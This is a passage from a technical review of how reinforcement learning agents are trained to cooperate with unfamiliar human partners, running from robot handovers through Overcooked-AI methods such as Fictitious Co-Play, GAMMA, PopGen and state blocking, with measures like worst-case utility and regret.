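# Training agents to work with any human partner within assumed limits of behaviour

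## The problem of acting well with a person the agent has never met

When a robot hands an object to a person, it has to time the opening of its gripper to avoid dropping the object or tugging it against the person. The right moment depends on the person, and in a hospital or a home the robot will often face someone new. Exoskeletons, table tennis robots and agents in cooperative video games face the same problem. Engineers now train many such systems by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves through trial and error. Much of this training takes place in simulation, so the engineers also have to simulate people, and in doing so they decide in advance which human behaviours the system will be ready for. The *behavioural bound* is the set of human behaviours that they assume and that the training or a mathematical guarantee covers.

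Even a simple robot can depend on an assumption about how people will behave. *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023) analysed handovers with 68 people who had never physically interacted with the robot before. The robot held out an object, asked the person to take it, and let go once a sensor in its wrist measured a pull of 3 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 grams. This rule assumed that people would pull. Some people had the object out of the gripper within three seconds of touching it. Others held it cautiously, then pulled harder when they realised nothing was happening. A third group never pulled hard enough; they held the object and waited, and a few told the robot to release it, which had no effect. For these people, the designers had added a timer that opened the gripper ten seconds after the request, and a broad gripper base that kept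 the object from dropping.

### The task in symbols

The usual model for a task like this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it for any number of agents, and *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan et al., 2022) uses the two-player version for a caregiving robot. At each time step, the robot and the person act simultaneously, the world changes, and both receive the same reward.

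| Symbol | Meaning | In the handover |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | where both hands and the object are, the forces on the object, how firm the person's grip is |
| A and B | the actions open to the robot and to the person | move or open the gripper; reach, grip, pull, wait |
| P(s, a, b, s′) | the probability that actions a and b turn state s into state s′ | how the object moves when both hold it |
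| R(s, a, b) | the shared reward | positive for a completed handover, negative for a drop |
| X and Y | what the robot and the person can observe | wrist forces and hand positions; sight and touch |
| O(a, b, s′, x, y) | the probability of observations x and y after the actions a and b have led to s′ | sensor noise, blocked views |
| T | the number of steps | how long the encounter lasts |

"Partially observable" means that neither party sees the whole state. The robot, for example, has to use forces and movement to infer how firm the grip is. He and colleagues also treat the person's needs as part of the hidden state. In their setup, the robot receives the reward signal only in simulation, where the programmers know what the simulated person wants, so it cannot keep learning from reward once it meets a real patient.

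The robot's policy π is a rule that turns everything the robot has observed so far into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The person also acts on what he or she has sensed, and the rule that describes this is the *partner policy*, written h. The term does not imply that people follow explicit rules. The score of a pair is its expected total reward,

U(π, h) = E[ R(s₁, a₁, b₁) + R(s₂, a₂, b₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T, b_T) ],

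where E averages over chance in the world and in both policies. In Amato's general problem the solution is a joint policy, one rule for each agent, and a designer may choose them all to fit together. Here the designers choose π and have to take h as it comes.

### Learning from practice partners

Reinforcement learning finds π by trial. The agent acts, collects reward, and adjusts the parameters of its network so that actions with better results become more probable. Many of the systems in this field use one algorithm for the adjustment, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed to prevent destructively large updates. For each action in a batch of experience, PPO computes the ratio r between its probability under the new policy and under the old one, and an estimate Â of how much better the action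 turned out than expected. It then maximises the average of

min( r · Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â ),

with ε at, say, 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more probable, the objective offers no reason to push it further on that batch. The limit matters a good deal. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version with no limit −0.39. Note that PPO maximises an average over whatever the agent happened to experience. A type of partner who appears in one practice episode in a hundred supplies about a hundredth of the data.

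The *best response* to a particular partner policy h is the policy π with the highest U(π, h). In *self-play*, the agent trains with copies of itself, which requires no human data and has produced superhuman players of chess and Go. Self-play has a known defect in cooperative tasks. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives a small game that demonstrates it. Two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they both receive 1 point for any of nine levers, or 0.9 for the remaining one. Self-play agents settle on one of the 1-point levers and score perfectly with themselves. Two agents from separate training runs have no reason to settle on the same lever, and if they pick among the nine at random they score about 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if both chose the remaining lever, but self-play agents never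 choose it.

The same thing happens with physical objects. In *When Will You Hand It Over?*, Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to receive a parcel from a simulated giver that learned alongside it. In two training runs, the robot completed 95% and 89.5% of handovers with its own partner, but only 30.5% in both runs with scripted givers it had never met. The cause was mostly timing. The giver shared the robot's reward, which any delay reduced, so it always began its offer at once, and the robot learned to take the parcel in mid-motion at a fixed moment. When the researchers changed only the familiar partner's start time, delaying it by one second, success fell from 95% to 6% in one run and from 87% to 33.5% in the other.

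A false expectation about the other player does more harm in cooperation than in competition. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small decision trees. In the competitive one, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points but gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, an agent that plans for a perfect partner expects 8 points but gets 1, the worst outcome on the tree, when the partner makes a mistake.

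The literature commonly uses two names for the general problem. *Zero-shot coordination* means working with a new partner without further training. Hu and colleagues meant this more narrowly, with the partner being another agent whose designers also prepared it to work with strangers. People are not prepared in that way, and later writers often use the term more loosely. *Ad hoc teamwork* is the broader problem of cooperating with teammates one does not control. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, characterise it by three assumptions: the agent cannot coordinate with its teammates beforehand, it cannot change their policies, and everyone shares an objective, though individuals may also have private aims that do not conflict with it. They treat zero-shot coordination as the special case in which all rewards are identical.

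### A partner as part of the environment

Suppose for a moment that the designers know the partner policy and that it stays fixed. From the robot's side the person is then one more thing that moves with certain probabilities, like a door on a spring. If h(s, b) is the probability that the person takes action b in state s, the robot's action a leads from s to s′ with probability

P_h(s, a, s′) = Σ_b h(s, b) · P(s, a, b, s′),

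where the sum runs over everything the person might do. The person has vanished into the transition probabilities, and what remains is a single-agent problem of the kind that PPO handles. Carroll and colleagues did exactly this: they fitted a model to recorded human play, put it inside the game as part of the dynamics, and ran PPO on the result. A partner with a memory fits too, provided that the state includes what the partner remembers. The simplification is large. Amato describes the effort of solving a Dec-POMDP exactly as essentially doubly exponential, against essentially exponential for one agent with partial observations.

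When there are many possible partners, the common procedure is to draw one at the start of each practice episode and keep it until the end, as Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) do in *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*. The agent is not told which partner was drawn, but if it has a memory, it can use the partner's behaviour so far as evidence. For example, a partner who has touched a cup for two seconds without gripping it is not one of the quick ones. Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021), in *Behaviour-conditioned policies for cooperative reinforcement learning tasks*, used a separate network to estimate the partner's type during the task and pass the estimate to the network that acts.

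The assumption of a fixed partner is restrictive, though. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment with repeated handovers, 48 of the 68 participants changed how they took the object during the session. Of these, 27 made a large change, from pulling to not pulling at all or the reverse. Designers can also treat a learning partner as part of the environment, but then they have to model how people learn.

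Roboticists deal with uncertain physics through *domain randomisation*, in which they vary friction, payload, lighting or textures between simulated episodes so that the policy has to cope with the whole range. He et al. argue that this method works poorly for uncertainty about people, because a person also acts, with preferences, strategies and capabilities that are hard to capture in a simulated population. Roboticists can measure friction, find its plausible extremes and sample between them. A partner policy, however, assigns an action to every history of observations, and the number of possible policies grows very quickly. If a person has two possible observations and two possible actions, and acts five times, Amato's counting formula gives 31 possible histories and 2³¹ deterministic policies, which is more than two billion. Hardly any of these resemble human behaviour, and nobody has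 a list of those that do.

Adding more practice partners does not solve this by itself. Khoshnazar and colleagues kept up to eight earlier versions of the giver as additional partners, but all of them had inherited the habit of starting immediately, so the robot encountered only one kind of timing.

### What a behavioural bound can look like

The most concrete bound is a finite population of partner policies, h₁ to hₙ, with which the agent practises. This is also called the *training population*. Keurulainen and colleagues, for example, took partners from different stages of self-play to obtain novices, intermediates and skilled players. Designers can test the agent with every partner in the population to find the one it does worst with. A real person will almost never be in the population, so designers hope that it includes a similar partner.

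Instead of a list of partners, training can use a single template whose parameters vary within a range. Khoshnazar and colleagues repaired their robot this way. In each episode, the giver's hand had to stay at rest for a hidden time between 0 and 1 second before the offer could begin. After 300 further training updates, success with the unfamiliar scripted givers rose from 30.5% to about 80% in both runs, while the same amount of extra training without the delay raised it only to 35% and 41%. A range contains infinitely many partners, but they differ only in the ways that somebody thought to vary. The researchers knew to vary the delay because they had first diagnosed the failure.

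Limits on actions restrict what a person can do at any one moment, but not the strategy they follow. In the same simulation, the giver's hand could not move faster than 1 metre per second or accelerate at more than 5 metres per second squared. A giver bound only by these limits could still hesitate, turn back or hold on to the parcel for a minute. A guarantee that covers every partner within physical limits is therefore very broad, and the robot may have to be very cautious to meet it, since it must allow for the most awkward movement those limits permit.

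One way to reduce the caution is to consider only sufficiently likely actions. A learned model m assigns a probability to each action b the person might take next, and the designers protect against the set of actions for which m(b, history) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold. This set changes from moment to moment. For example, a hand that is closing on a cup will probably not fly upwards. If the model gives too low a probability to something that people in fact do, the set leaves out that action and the guarantee no longer covers it.

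Finally, the designers may assume that users come from a distribution D. A distribution can include every possible user, but it gives rare users little weight. Results then apply to new users only on average, and only if those users also come from D. He and colleagues therefore use one distribution for training and a different one for testing. An *out-of-distribution partner* is one whose behaviour the training population or the assumed distribution does not cover.

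### Average utility, worst-case utility and regret

Whether a policy is good within its bound depends on the measure. Let p(h) be the probability of meeting partner h. The average utility of π is

U_avg(π) = Σ_h p(h) · U(π, h),

and its *worst-case utility* is the score with the partner in the set with whom it does worst,

U_min(π) = min_h U(π, h).

*Regret* compares the score with what was possible with that partner:

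Reg(π, h) = max_π′ U(π′, h) − U(π, h).

The first term is the score of the best response to h, so regret is the score lost by not knowing the partner in advance. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all partners in the set. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) use all of these measures, with equal weights in the average, and train policies directly for the worst-case measures (minimax training). They recommend worst-case utility where a score below some threshold is unacceptable, as in surgery.

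An invented example shows how the measures differ. A robot holds out a cup to a person, who needs 1, 2 or 3 seconds to grip it, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. These three kinds of people make up the behavioural bound. The utility of a handover is minus the error in the release time, in seconds. The last column of the table is for a person outside the bound.

| Robot's policy | Average cost | Worst cost | Cost with a person who needs 6 s |
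|---|---|---|---|
| Release at 1 s | 0.4 | 2 | 5 |
| Release at 2 s | 0.8 | 1 | 4 |
| Read the person's speed and release at 1, 2 or 3 s | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Releasing at 1 second is perfect for most people, one second early for a fifth of them and two seconds early for a tenth, so the average error is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 seconds. Releasing at 2 seconds is off by one second for everyone except the middle group, so the average error is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 seconds, but the error is never more than one second. No fixed release time has a lower average error than the first policy or a lower worst-case error than the second. The better choice depends partly on how far one trusts the probabilities. If fewer than half of people are ready after 1 second, releasing at 2 seconds also has the lower average error.

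A robot that knew the person in advance could always achieve a cost of 0, so here regret equals cost. The two differ if the set also includes somebody whose handover costs 3 whatever the robot does, perhaps because of a severe tremor. Every policy then has a worst-case cost of 3, so that measure can no longer rank them. Regret with this person is 0 because nothing better was possible, so the worst-case regrets remain 2, 1 and 0.

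The adaptive policy does better on every measure because a person's speed reveals what the agent needs to know early enough for it to adapt. Ignoring such a clue can make performance much worse. Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships* that in some tasks even the best non-adaptive policy has arbitrarily large regret.

The next person needs 6 seconds. The fixed policies are wrong by 5 and 4 seconds. The adaptive policy is wrong by 3, because nobody in training needed more than 3 seconds and it never waits longer than that. It is still the best of the three, but its perfect results inside the bound did not reveal this error. All three policies also let go too early, so the cup falls, and an error measure that treats early and late release alike understates the damage. The pull sensor in Khanna and colleagues' robot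 would have worked well for this person, provided the person pulled.

The robot has some theoretical protection when a user is close to the assumed limits of behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues show that if the robot plays the best response to a type of user at distance δ from the true one, its loss is at most a term proportional to δ/(1 − γ) plus a term proportional to √δ/(1 − γ)², where γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. The guarantee is weak for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and the other constants at 1, the total reward is at most 100, and the bound on the loss exceeds that when δ reaches 0.00005.

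An agent can do well or badly with partners whose behaviour falls outside the assumed limits. Khoshnazar and colleagues tested their repaired robot with givers who started later than any delay in training. It succeeded in 77% of handovers in one case and 55.5% in the other, up from 23.5% and 11% before the repair. But when the giver withdrew for good if the parcel moved more than 3 centimetres before the release, every version of the robot succeeded less than 5% of the time. Both tests took place in simulation, with no person involved.

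Two questions for any system of this kind are therefore how well the policy does with partners inside its behavioural bound, on average and at worst, and what happens when a person behaves outside that bound.

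## A cooking game: practising with a population of self-taught partners

Overcooked-AI is a simulated kitchen in which researchers have tested many ways of preparing agents for unfamiliar partners. Carroll and colleagues built it in 2019 as a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small grid. To make and serve a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, collect the soup with a plate and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with the square in front, for example to pick up an onion. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments with people, a game lasted 400 steps, or about a minute.

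Their five kitchens became the standard set. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents separately in each kitchen and then paired them in every combination. The last two columns of the table show the results.

| Kitchen | What the cooks have to coordinate | Points with its own copy | Points with an agent from another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Moving around a small shared room without colliding | 259 | 257 |
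| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work between two rooms, one closer to the onions and the other closer to the serving counter | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | Walking round a ring in the same direction | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | Handing over onions and plates, because neither cook can make and serve a soup alone | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a central counter, which is faster than carrying them around it | 163 | 59 |

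In Counter Circuit, an agent paired with its copy delivered about eight soups. Two agents from different runs delivered about three on average, and some pairs failed completely. The tight spaces are part of the reason. In Coordination Ring, the cooks do well if they both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, but they block each other if they walk in opposite directions. The choice of direction is arbitrary, like the choice of lever in Hu and colleagues' game.

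### Practising with a model of recorded players

Carroll and colleagues wanted to know whether agents would do better with people after practising with something that played like a person. They recorded pairs of people playing online and kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They then trained a small neural network to predict which of the six actions a player would take next, given the state of the kitchen, including the distances to the nearest onion, the pots and the other cook. This method, called *behavioural cloning*, uses no reward. The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other repeatedly, so the researchers made a clone act at random after three steps in the same position.

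The researchers divided the recordings into two halves and trained a clone on each. One clone was the agent's practice partner, and the other, the *human proxy*, took the place of real people in tests. In most kitchens, an agent that practised with the clone from the start left the work to its competent partner and never learned to cook well. Training in four of the five kitchens therefore began with self-play and moved gradually to the clone. Later work calls this procedure behavioural cloning play.

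The recordings also set the behavioural bound. Carroll and colleagues discarded games in which a pair scored less than roughly what one person could have scored alone. The clone therefore imitates reasonably skilled people who were trying to cooperate, and it blends all of them into one partner.

Self-play agents scored far lower with the human proxy than with copies of themselves, and they struggled to do as well as a clone in the same role. Agents that had practised with a clone did much better. The researchers then recruited 60 people and assigned each to one of three agents. One had trained by self-play, one with the clone, and one in a group of three agents that learned together, with copies of the best replacing the worst. Everyone played all five kitchens. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other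 two. Across all five kitchens, its advantage over the self-play agent was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy, and the researchers suspected this was because people adapt. In Cramped Room, self-play agents stuck to one route to the serving counter even when somebody was standing in it. People worked this out and kept clear, which the proxy could not do. Other habits were harder to work around. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one.

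Some participants watched the agent or got in its way instead of cooperating. Carroll and colleagues guessed that these people were trying to find out how it would fail. The researchers removed 41 games before the main analysis. With those games included, the clone-trained agent's advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Uncooperative games add noise, so this does not prove that the agent handled such people badly. But the study's clearest result applies to people who behaved roughly as the designers had assumed.

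The clone may have helped by teaching the agent what people do, or its erratic play may simply have led the agent into a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely but could not rule it out. Gessler and colleagues later found good evidence that variety of situations matters a great deal. They collected situations that arose when agents from different runs played together and started self-play games from them, so each agent still trained only with itself. Scores with an agent from another run rose from 96 to 198 in Coordination Ring, from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination and from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit. Much of what had looked like a clash of conventions therefore happened because one cook's timing or route put the other in a position it had never seen.

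### Fictitious Co-Play

Recording human games is slow and expensive. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) proposed Fictitious Co-Play, a two-stage method that needs no recordings of human play.

In the first stage, the researchers trained 32 practice partners by self-play, differing only in the random starting values of their networks. Because the agents trained separately, they could develop different habits, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise. During each run, the researchers saved a copy of the network, or *checkpoint*, every 10 million steps. From each run's hundred checkpoints, they kept three with different levels of skill: the untrained network, the fully trained one, and the one whose score was closest to half the final score. Including the less skilled partners required no extra training, because every run passes through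 these levels. This gave a training population of 32 × 3 = 96 partners.

In the second stage, a new agent practised with this population. Each game paired it with a randomly drawn partner whose network no longer changed, so only the agent learned. Its network had a memory, so it could adjust to its partner during the game. The agent was trained to be a best response to the population as a whole, with all 96 partners counting equally. Some later methods give difficult partners more weight.

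How the partners were trained limits the range of behaviour the agent is prepared for. The trained partners all learned from the same reward, so they all work towards delivering soup but differ in how, and how well, they do it. The other third of the population is untrained and helps little. The method therefore prepares an agent for competent cooks, half-competent cooks and people who are not much help. It does not deliberately include people with a different goal, such as stocking the counters with plates, or skilled players who stop halfway through to answer the phone. It also assumes that a half-trained network is a fair substitute for a human beginner, although the two may make different mistakes.

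The researchers tested how much the checkpoints mattered by leaving them out. The table gives the average number of soups in a simulated game of 540 steps, across all five kitchens.

| Test partner | Fictitious Co-Play | Only fully trained partners | Only fully trained partners, with varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill and design | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
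| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The last row partly reflects practice, since only the full method had trained with partners of that kind. The first row is more informative because none of these agents had practised with a model of human play. The checkpoints still more than doubled the score there. The number of training runs mattered less: with the human proxy, 4 runs gave 8.4 soups, 32 gave 10.6 and 128 gave 10.8.

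Strouse and colleagues then tested the agents with 114 people. Each person played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of partners and, after every second game, said which of the last two they preferred. They earned 10 cents a dish, and the average bonus of $6.74 corresponds to about 67 dishes per person, or a little over three per game, across all the agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more dishes than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a group of 32 that learned together, or by behavioural cloning play (p < 0.001 in each case), and did at least as well as those teams in each kitchen.

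People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, though less decisively. The preference was clear over self-play (p < 0.001) but only just significant over behavioural cloning play (p = 0.047). In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, participants sometimes favoured a different agent. People liked the clone-trained agent better than an agent from the jointly trained group, even though teams with either agent delivered similar amounts.

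The recorded movements may explain the higher scores. People stood still for much of the game. Fully trained self-play partners rarely do this, so an agent that has trained only with such partners is not used to it. The Fictitious Co-Play agent had practised with partners who moved little, and in four of the five kitchens it moved more than the other agents, which suggests it got stuck less often. It also used both pots about equally, much as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

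The small amount of human data weakens the comparison with behavioural cloning play. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen, though these were longer than the games people played with the agents, and used half of the data for the practice clone. They found their clones about as good as the earlier ones, but more human data might have narrowed the gap. They also noted that a more complicated game could require an unrealistically large population, and that the agent would be a poor partner if people approached the task in ways the reward did not capture.

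### Testing the unusual cases

An average over 114 people is weak evidence of how the agent would handle the rare person who does something odd. If one person in 200 had a habit that paralyses the agent, a study with 60 participants would have about a 74% chance of including nobody with that habit, and a study with 114 would have about a 56% chance. Among a product's million users, about 5,000 would have it.

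Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed the unit test from software engineering as a remedy. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. The researchers tested agents in kitchen situations the same way, using only situations where the right move would be obvious to a human observer. Their work predates Fictitious Co-Play, so the agents they tested had practised with models of people.

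| What is unusual | Situation | The agent passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the kitchen | A finished soup is on a counter | delivers it |
| The state of the kitchen | An onion or plate that the agent needs is on a counter | picks it up |
| The state of the kitchen | The agent is holding the wrong object | puts it down |
| The state of the kitchen | The agent starts in an unlikely place | plays on as normal |
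| The state of the kitchen | The counters hold an unlikely number of objects | plays on as normal |
| The partner | The partner blocks the dispenser that the agent needs | takes the object from a counter instead |
| The partner | Both hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | puts its own down |
| The partner | The agent is in the partner's way | moves aside |
| The partner, over time | The partner stands still | takes over the partner's tasks |
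| The partner, over time | The partner acts at random | takes over the partner's tasks |

Each situation had several versions with slightly different starting positions, because trained networks can react to details that should not matter. The researchers ran every test 50 times and counted the successes. They used four new kitchens to avoid designing the tests around familiar layouts, including one where the cooks have to share a corridor that fits only one of them at a time.

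They tried three remedies:

1. **Varied starts.** Practice games began from situations in recorded games between people.
2. **A better human model.** In place of a clone, the agent practised with a planning program that listed the tasks to be done, chose one and walked towards it. Its settings controlled how far it planned ahead, how readily it gave way and how often it paused. When the researchers fitted it to human games, it paused on about 60% of steps.
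3. **More partners.** The agent practised with 20 clones, 20 planners or ten of each, instead of just one partner.

None of the trained agents passed more than 65% of the tests. The tests were passable, since the planner, with its settings at full ability, passed 86% of those with unusual kitchens, 95% of those with unusual partners and 75% of those in which the partner's behaviour over time mattered. The 75% is odd because the planner had almost no memory and those tests were meant to require it. An agent can probably pass some of them by doing all the work itself, whoever its partner is. The clones, which served as practice partners, did worst. Knott and colleagues report that the best clone for each kitchen passed 21%, 45% and 29% of the three kinds of test, respectively.

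Varied starts helped most consistently, raising scores for nearly every kind of test and practice partner. An agent trained with a single planner did better in unusual kitchens than one trained with a single clone, but the advantage disappeared once both agents had varied starts. Training with twenty clones worked better than training with one, but twenty planners were no better than one and sometimes worse, possibly because they differed so much that the agent could not learn to handle them all. Increasing the number of planners further, up to 500, improved scores slowly.

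The researchers also measured each agent's average reward with 20 new partners, ten clones and ten planners. This is the usual way to compare agents, but the results often differed from those of the tests. Varied starts improved the test results but left the average reward unchanged for agents trained with clones and lowered it for agents trained with planners. A designer who looked only at the reward would therefore have rejected the most useful remedy. Training with a mixed population of clones and planners gave about the same test results as training with 20 clones but a much higher average reward, probably because the 20 new partners were the same kind of mixture. The whole gain in reward came from the kitchen with the narrow corridor.

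An invented example shows how an average can hide a serious weakness. Agent A earns 80 points in ordinary games and nothing when plates clutter the counters, which happens in 2% of games, so its average is 78.4. Agent B earns 76 whatever is on the counters. A has the higher average, but it is useless to anyone who leaves plates around, which some people may do in every game. Training can overlook the same weakness, because once an agent has found a good routine with its practice partners, it has little reason to explore states of the kitchen that the routine never produces.

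Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had published, including the clone-trained ones. Even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, putting plates on several counters stopped the agents from making progress. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up an onion and putting it down again.

Using a computer to search for the partner with whom the agent does worst is useless unless the partner's behaviour is limited. A partner who stands in front of the serving counter reduces every agent's score to zero, so that score doesn't show how good the agent is. Knott and colleagues therefore relied on human judgement about which strange behaviours a good agent ought to handle. Their list is open-ended, and they acknowledge that an agent that handled everything on it could still fail elsewhere.

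Fictitious Co-Play does directly address one item on the list, the partner who acts at random. The 8.6 soups with untrained networks, compared with 1.0 without the checkpoints, indicate that the agent had learned to do the work alone. The method does not directly address finished soups on counters and other unusual states, which appear during training only if one of the 96 partners or the agent happens to produce them.

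### Later results

All these scores are now dated, and researchers have since found other ways of making practice partners. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans*, 60 volunteers first played freely to explore the agents' behaviour, and consistently preferred agents trained with a newer method. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that agents trained with deliberately suboptimal partners did well with 40 people in the original kitchens.

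The largest recorded improvement came from a different approach, in which language models write the cook's policy as a computer program, test it in games with itself and revise it. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tried this in six harder kitchens from Gessler and colleagues, where each cook sees only part of the room and may not know the recipe. When paired, programs from separate runs scored between 120 and 218 points, depending on the kitchen and the language model. Fictitious Co-Play agents had scored between 1 and 46, although Gessler and colleagues had used a fairly small population, and a larger one might have done better. Every cook in this comparison was a program or trained network, paired with others made by the same method.

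## The same game with more varied partners and kitchens

Fictitious Co-Play prepares an agent to work with partners trained by self-play in one particular kitchen. Since 2024, researchers have tried several ways of widening these limits on partners' behaviour. They have sampled partners from a learned model, had a language model program partners to fit written descriptions, pushed partners to take detours, and rearranged the kitchen from game to game. On average, the resulting agents did better with unfamiliar partners than the baseline agents did. But the unfamiliar partners were sometimes other programs, sometimes imitations of recorded players and sometimes people, so the tests are not equally strong evidence.

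### How the methods create variety

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, start from recorded games and train a model that can produce new players. Their method, GAMMA, uses a *variational autoencoder*, which consists of two networks. The encoder reads a whole game and summarises one player's behaviour in a short vector z, the latent embedding. The decoder takes z and the player's history so far, and predicts the player's next action. Training maximises

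E[ Σ_t log p(a_t | z, history) ] − β · KL( q(z | game), N(0, I) ).

The first term is high when the decoder predicts the recorded actions well. In the second term, q is the encoder's distribution over z for a given game, N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution, KL measures how far q is from N(0, I), and β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty keeps the embeddings of real games in a region the researchers can later sample from. For each practice game, they draw a random z, have the decoder play the partner that z describes, and train the agent with PPO. A z that lies between two recorded styles can produce a partner who mixes them, so the agent is no longer limited to a fixed list of partners.

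The recordings can come from simulated players or from people. Because human recordings are scarce, the researchers also built a human-adaptive version. They trained the model on simulated players, adjusted it with a few dozen human games, then sampled z around the average embedding of those games. This shifts practice towards partners who resemble the recorded people.

A model of this kind has the same gaps as its data. Liang and colleagues designed a kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, where the cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. One of their simulated populations came from CoMeDi, a method by Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) that rewards each new partner for scoring badly with the earlier ones while guarding against deliberate sabotage. No cooks in this population used tomatoes, and GAMMA's model of it produced none that did. The agent trained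 with this model did poorly with people, though still better than an agent trained directly with the CoMeDi population.

Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, try to fill such gaps by specifying partners in words. They point out that two cooks can take different routes through a kitchen while both only carry onions. A method that rewards differences in movement would count these cooks as diverse, even though they leave the agent the same work. PopGen therefore asks a language model to describe different ways to play, such as specialising in moving onions to the pot. The model writes about twice as many descriptions as needed and then merges them into the best ones, because a search for difference alone tends to produce nonsense. It then turns each description into a short program that plays the game. The same model checks in trial games whether the program behaves as described,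 and a second model suggests corrections. The agent practises with the finished programs, more often with those it plays badly with.

The programs only partly match their descriptions. In the cooking game, the first model accepted 41% of trial games for the first drafts and 63% for the best of five drafts, from starting positions not used in the corrections. Training a partner on a reward function written by the language model worked less well, with 41% of games accepted even for the best attempts.

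*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* produces inefficient partners without writing or recording them. A practice partner loses points for coming close to a situation drawn from earlier games. It still has to deliver soup, so it learns a detour. If s̃ is the blocked situation and s′ the state after the partner's move, its reward for that step is

R − α / ( ‖s′ − s̃‖ + ε ),

where α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. One network receives the blocked situation as an input and can therefore play a whole family of partners. The agent itself plays the normal game, half the time with copies of itself and half the time with blocked partners, and has no access to what is blocked.

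Some blocks are too damaging to be useful. A partner who avoids picking up plates, for example, cannot serve anything. The researchers estimate how much each block lowers the expected score and gradually make the most damaging ones rarer. In Counter Circuit, agents from separate training runs scored 168 together when trained with the full method, and 38 when trained without the blocked partners. The method widens the assumed limits on partners' behaviour to include cooks who take awkward routes, but all of them are still trying to deliver soup.

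Variety can also come from the kitchen. Jha and colleagues introduced Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC) in 2025. In CEC, an agent trains only with copies of itself, but a program keeps changing the room's orientation and the positions of the onions, pots and serving counters. A fixed routine is then of little use, so the agent has to learn more general ways of sharing the work. This agrees with Gessler and colleagues' finding that many failures with strangers come from unfamiliar situations.

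CEC agents still learn some arbitrary habits. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested CEC in a simple game where two agents score by meeting at one of two goals and staying there. CEC agents did well when the goals moved, but lost points when the partner came from another training run. In Counter Circuit, some CEC agents also moved left while others turned to the pot in the same situation.

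Zhang and colleagues' own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), combines CEC with Fictitious Co-Play. They train six partners by self-play in changing kitchens and save each at an early, middle and late stage. A new agent then practises with these saved versions, again in changing kitchens. Jha and colleagues had tried to combine varied partners with varied kitchens, without much success. Zhang and colleagues added a second task, in which the network predicts the next state of the kitchen at every step from the game so far and its own action. The next state also depends on the partner's action, so good predictions require some knowledge of the partner. Without this task, the agent scored clearly lower with agents from other training runs.

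Most of CECP's advantage probably comes from the changing kitchens and the prediction task, because its partners are not unusually varied. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in a population differ in their choice of action in the same situation, with 0 meaning no difference. Averaged over the five original kitchens, CECP's partners scored 0.30, Fictitious Co-Play's 0.31 and CoMeDi's 0.43.

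### New individuals and new kinds of partner

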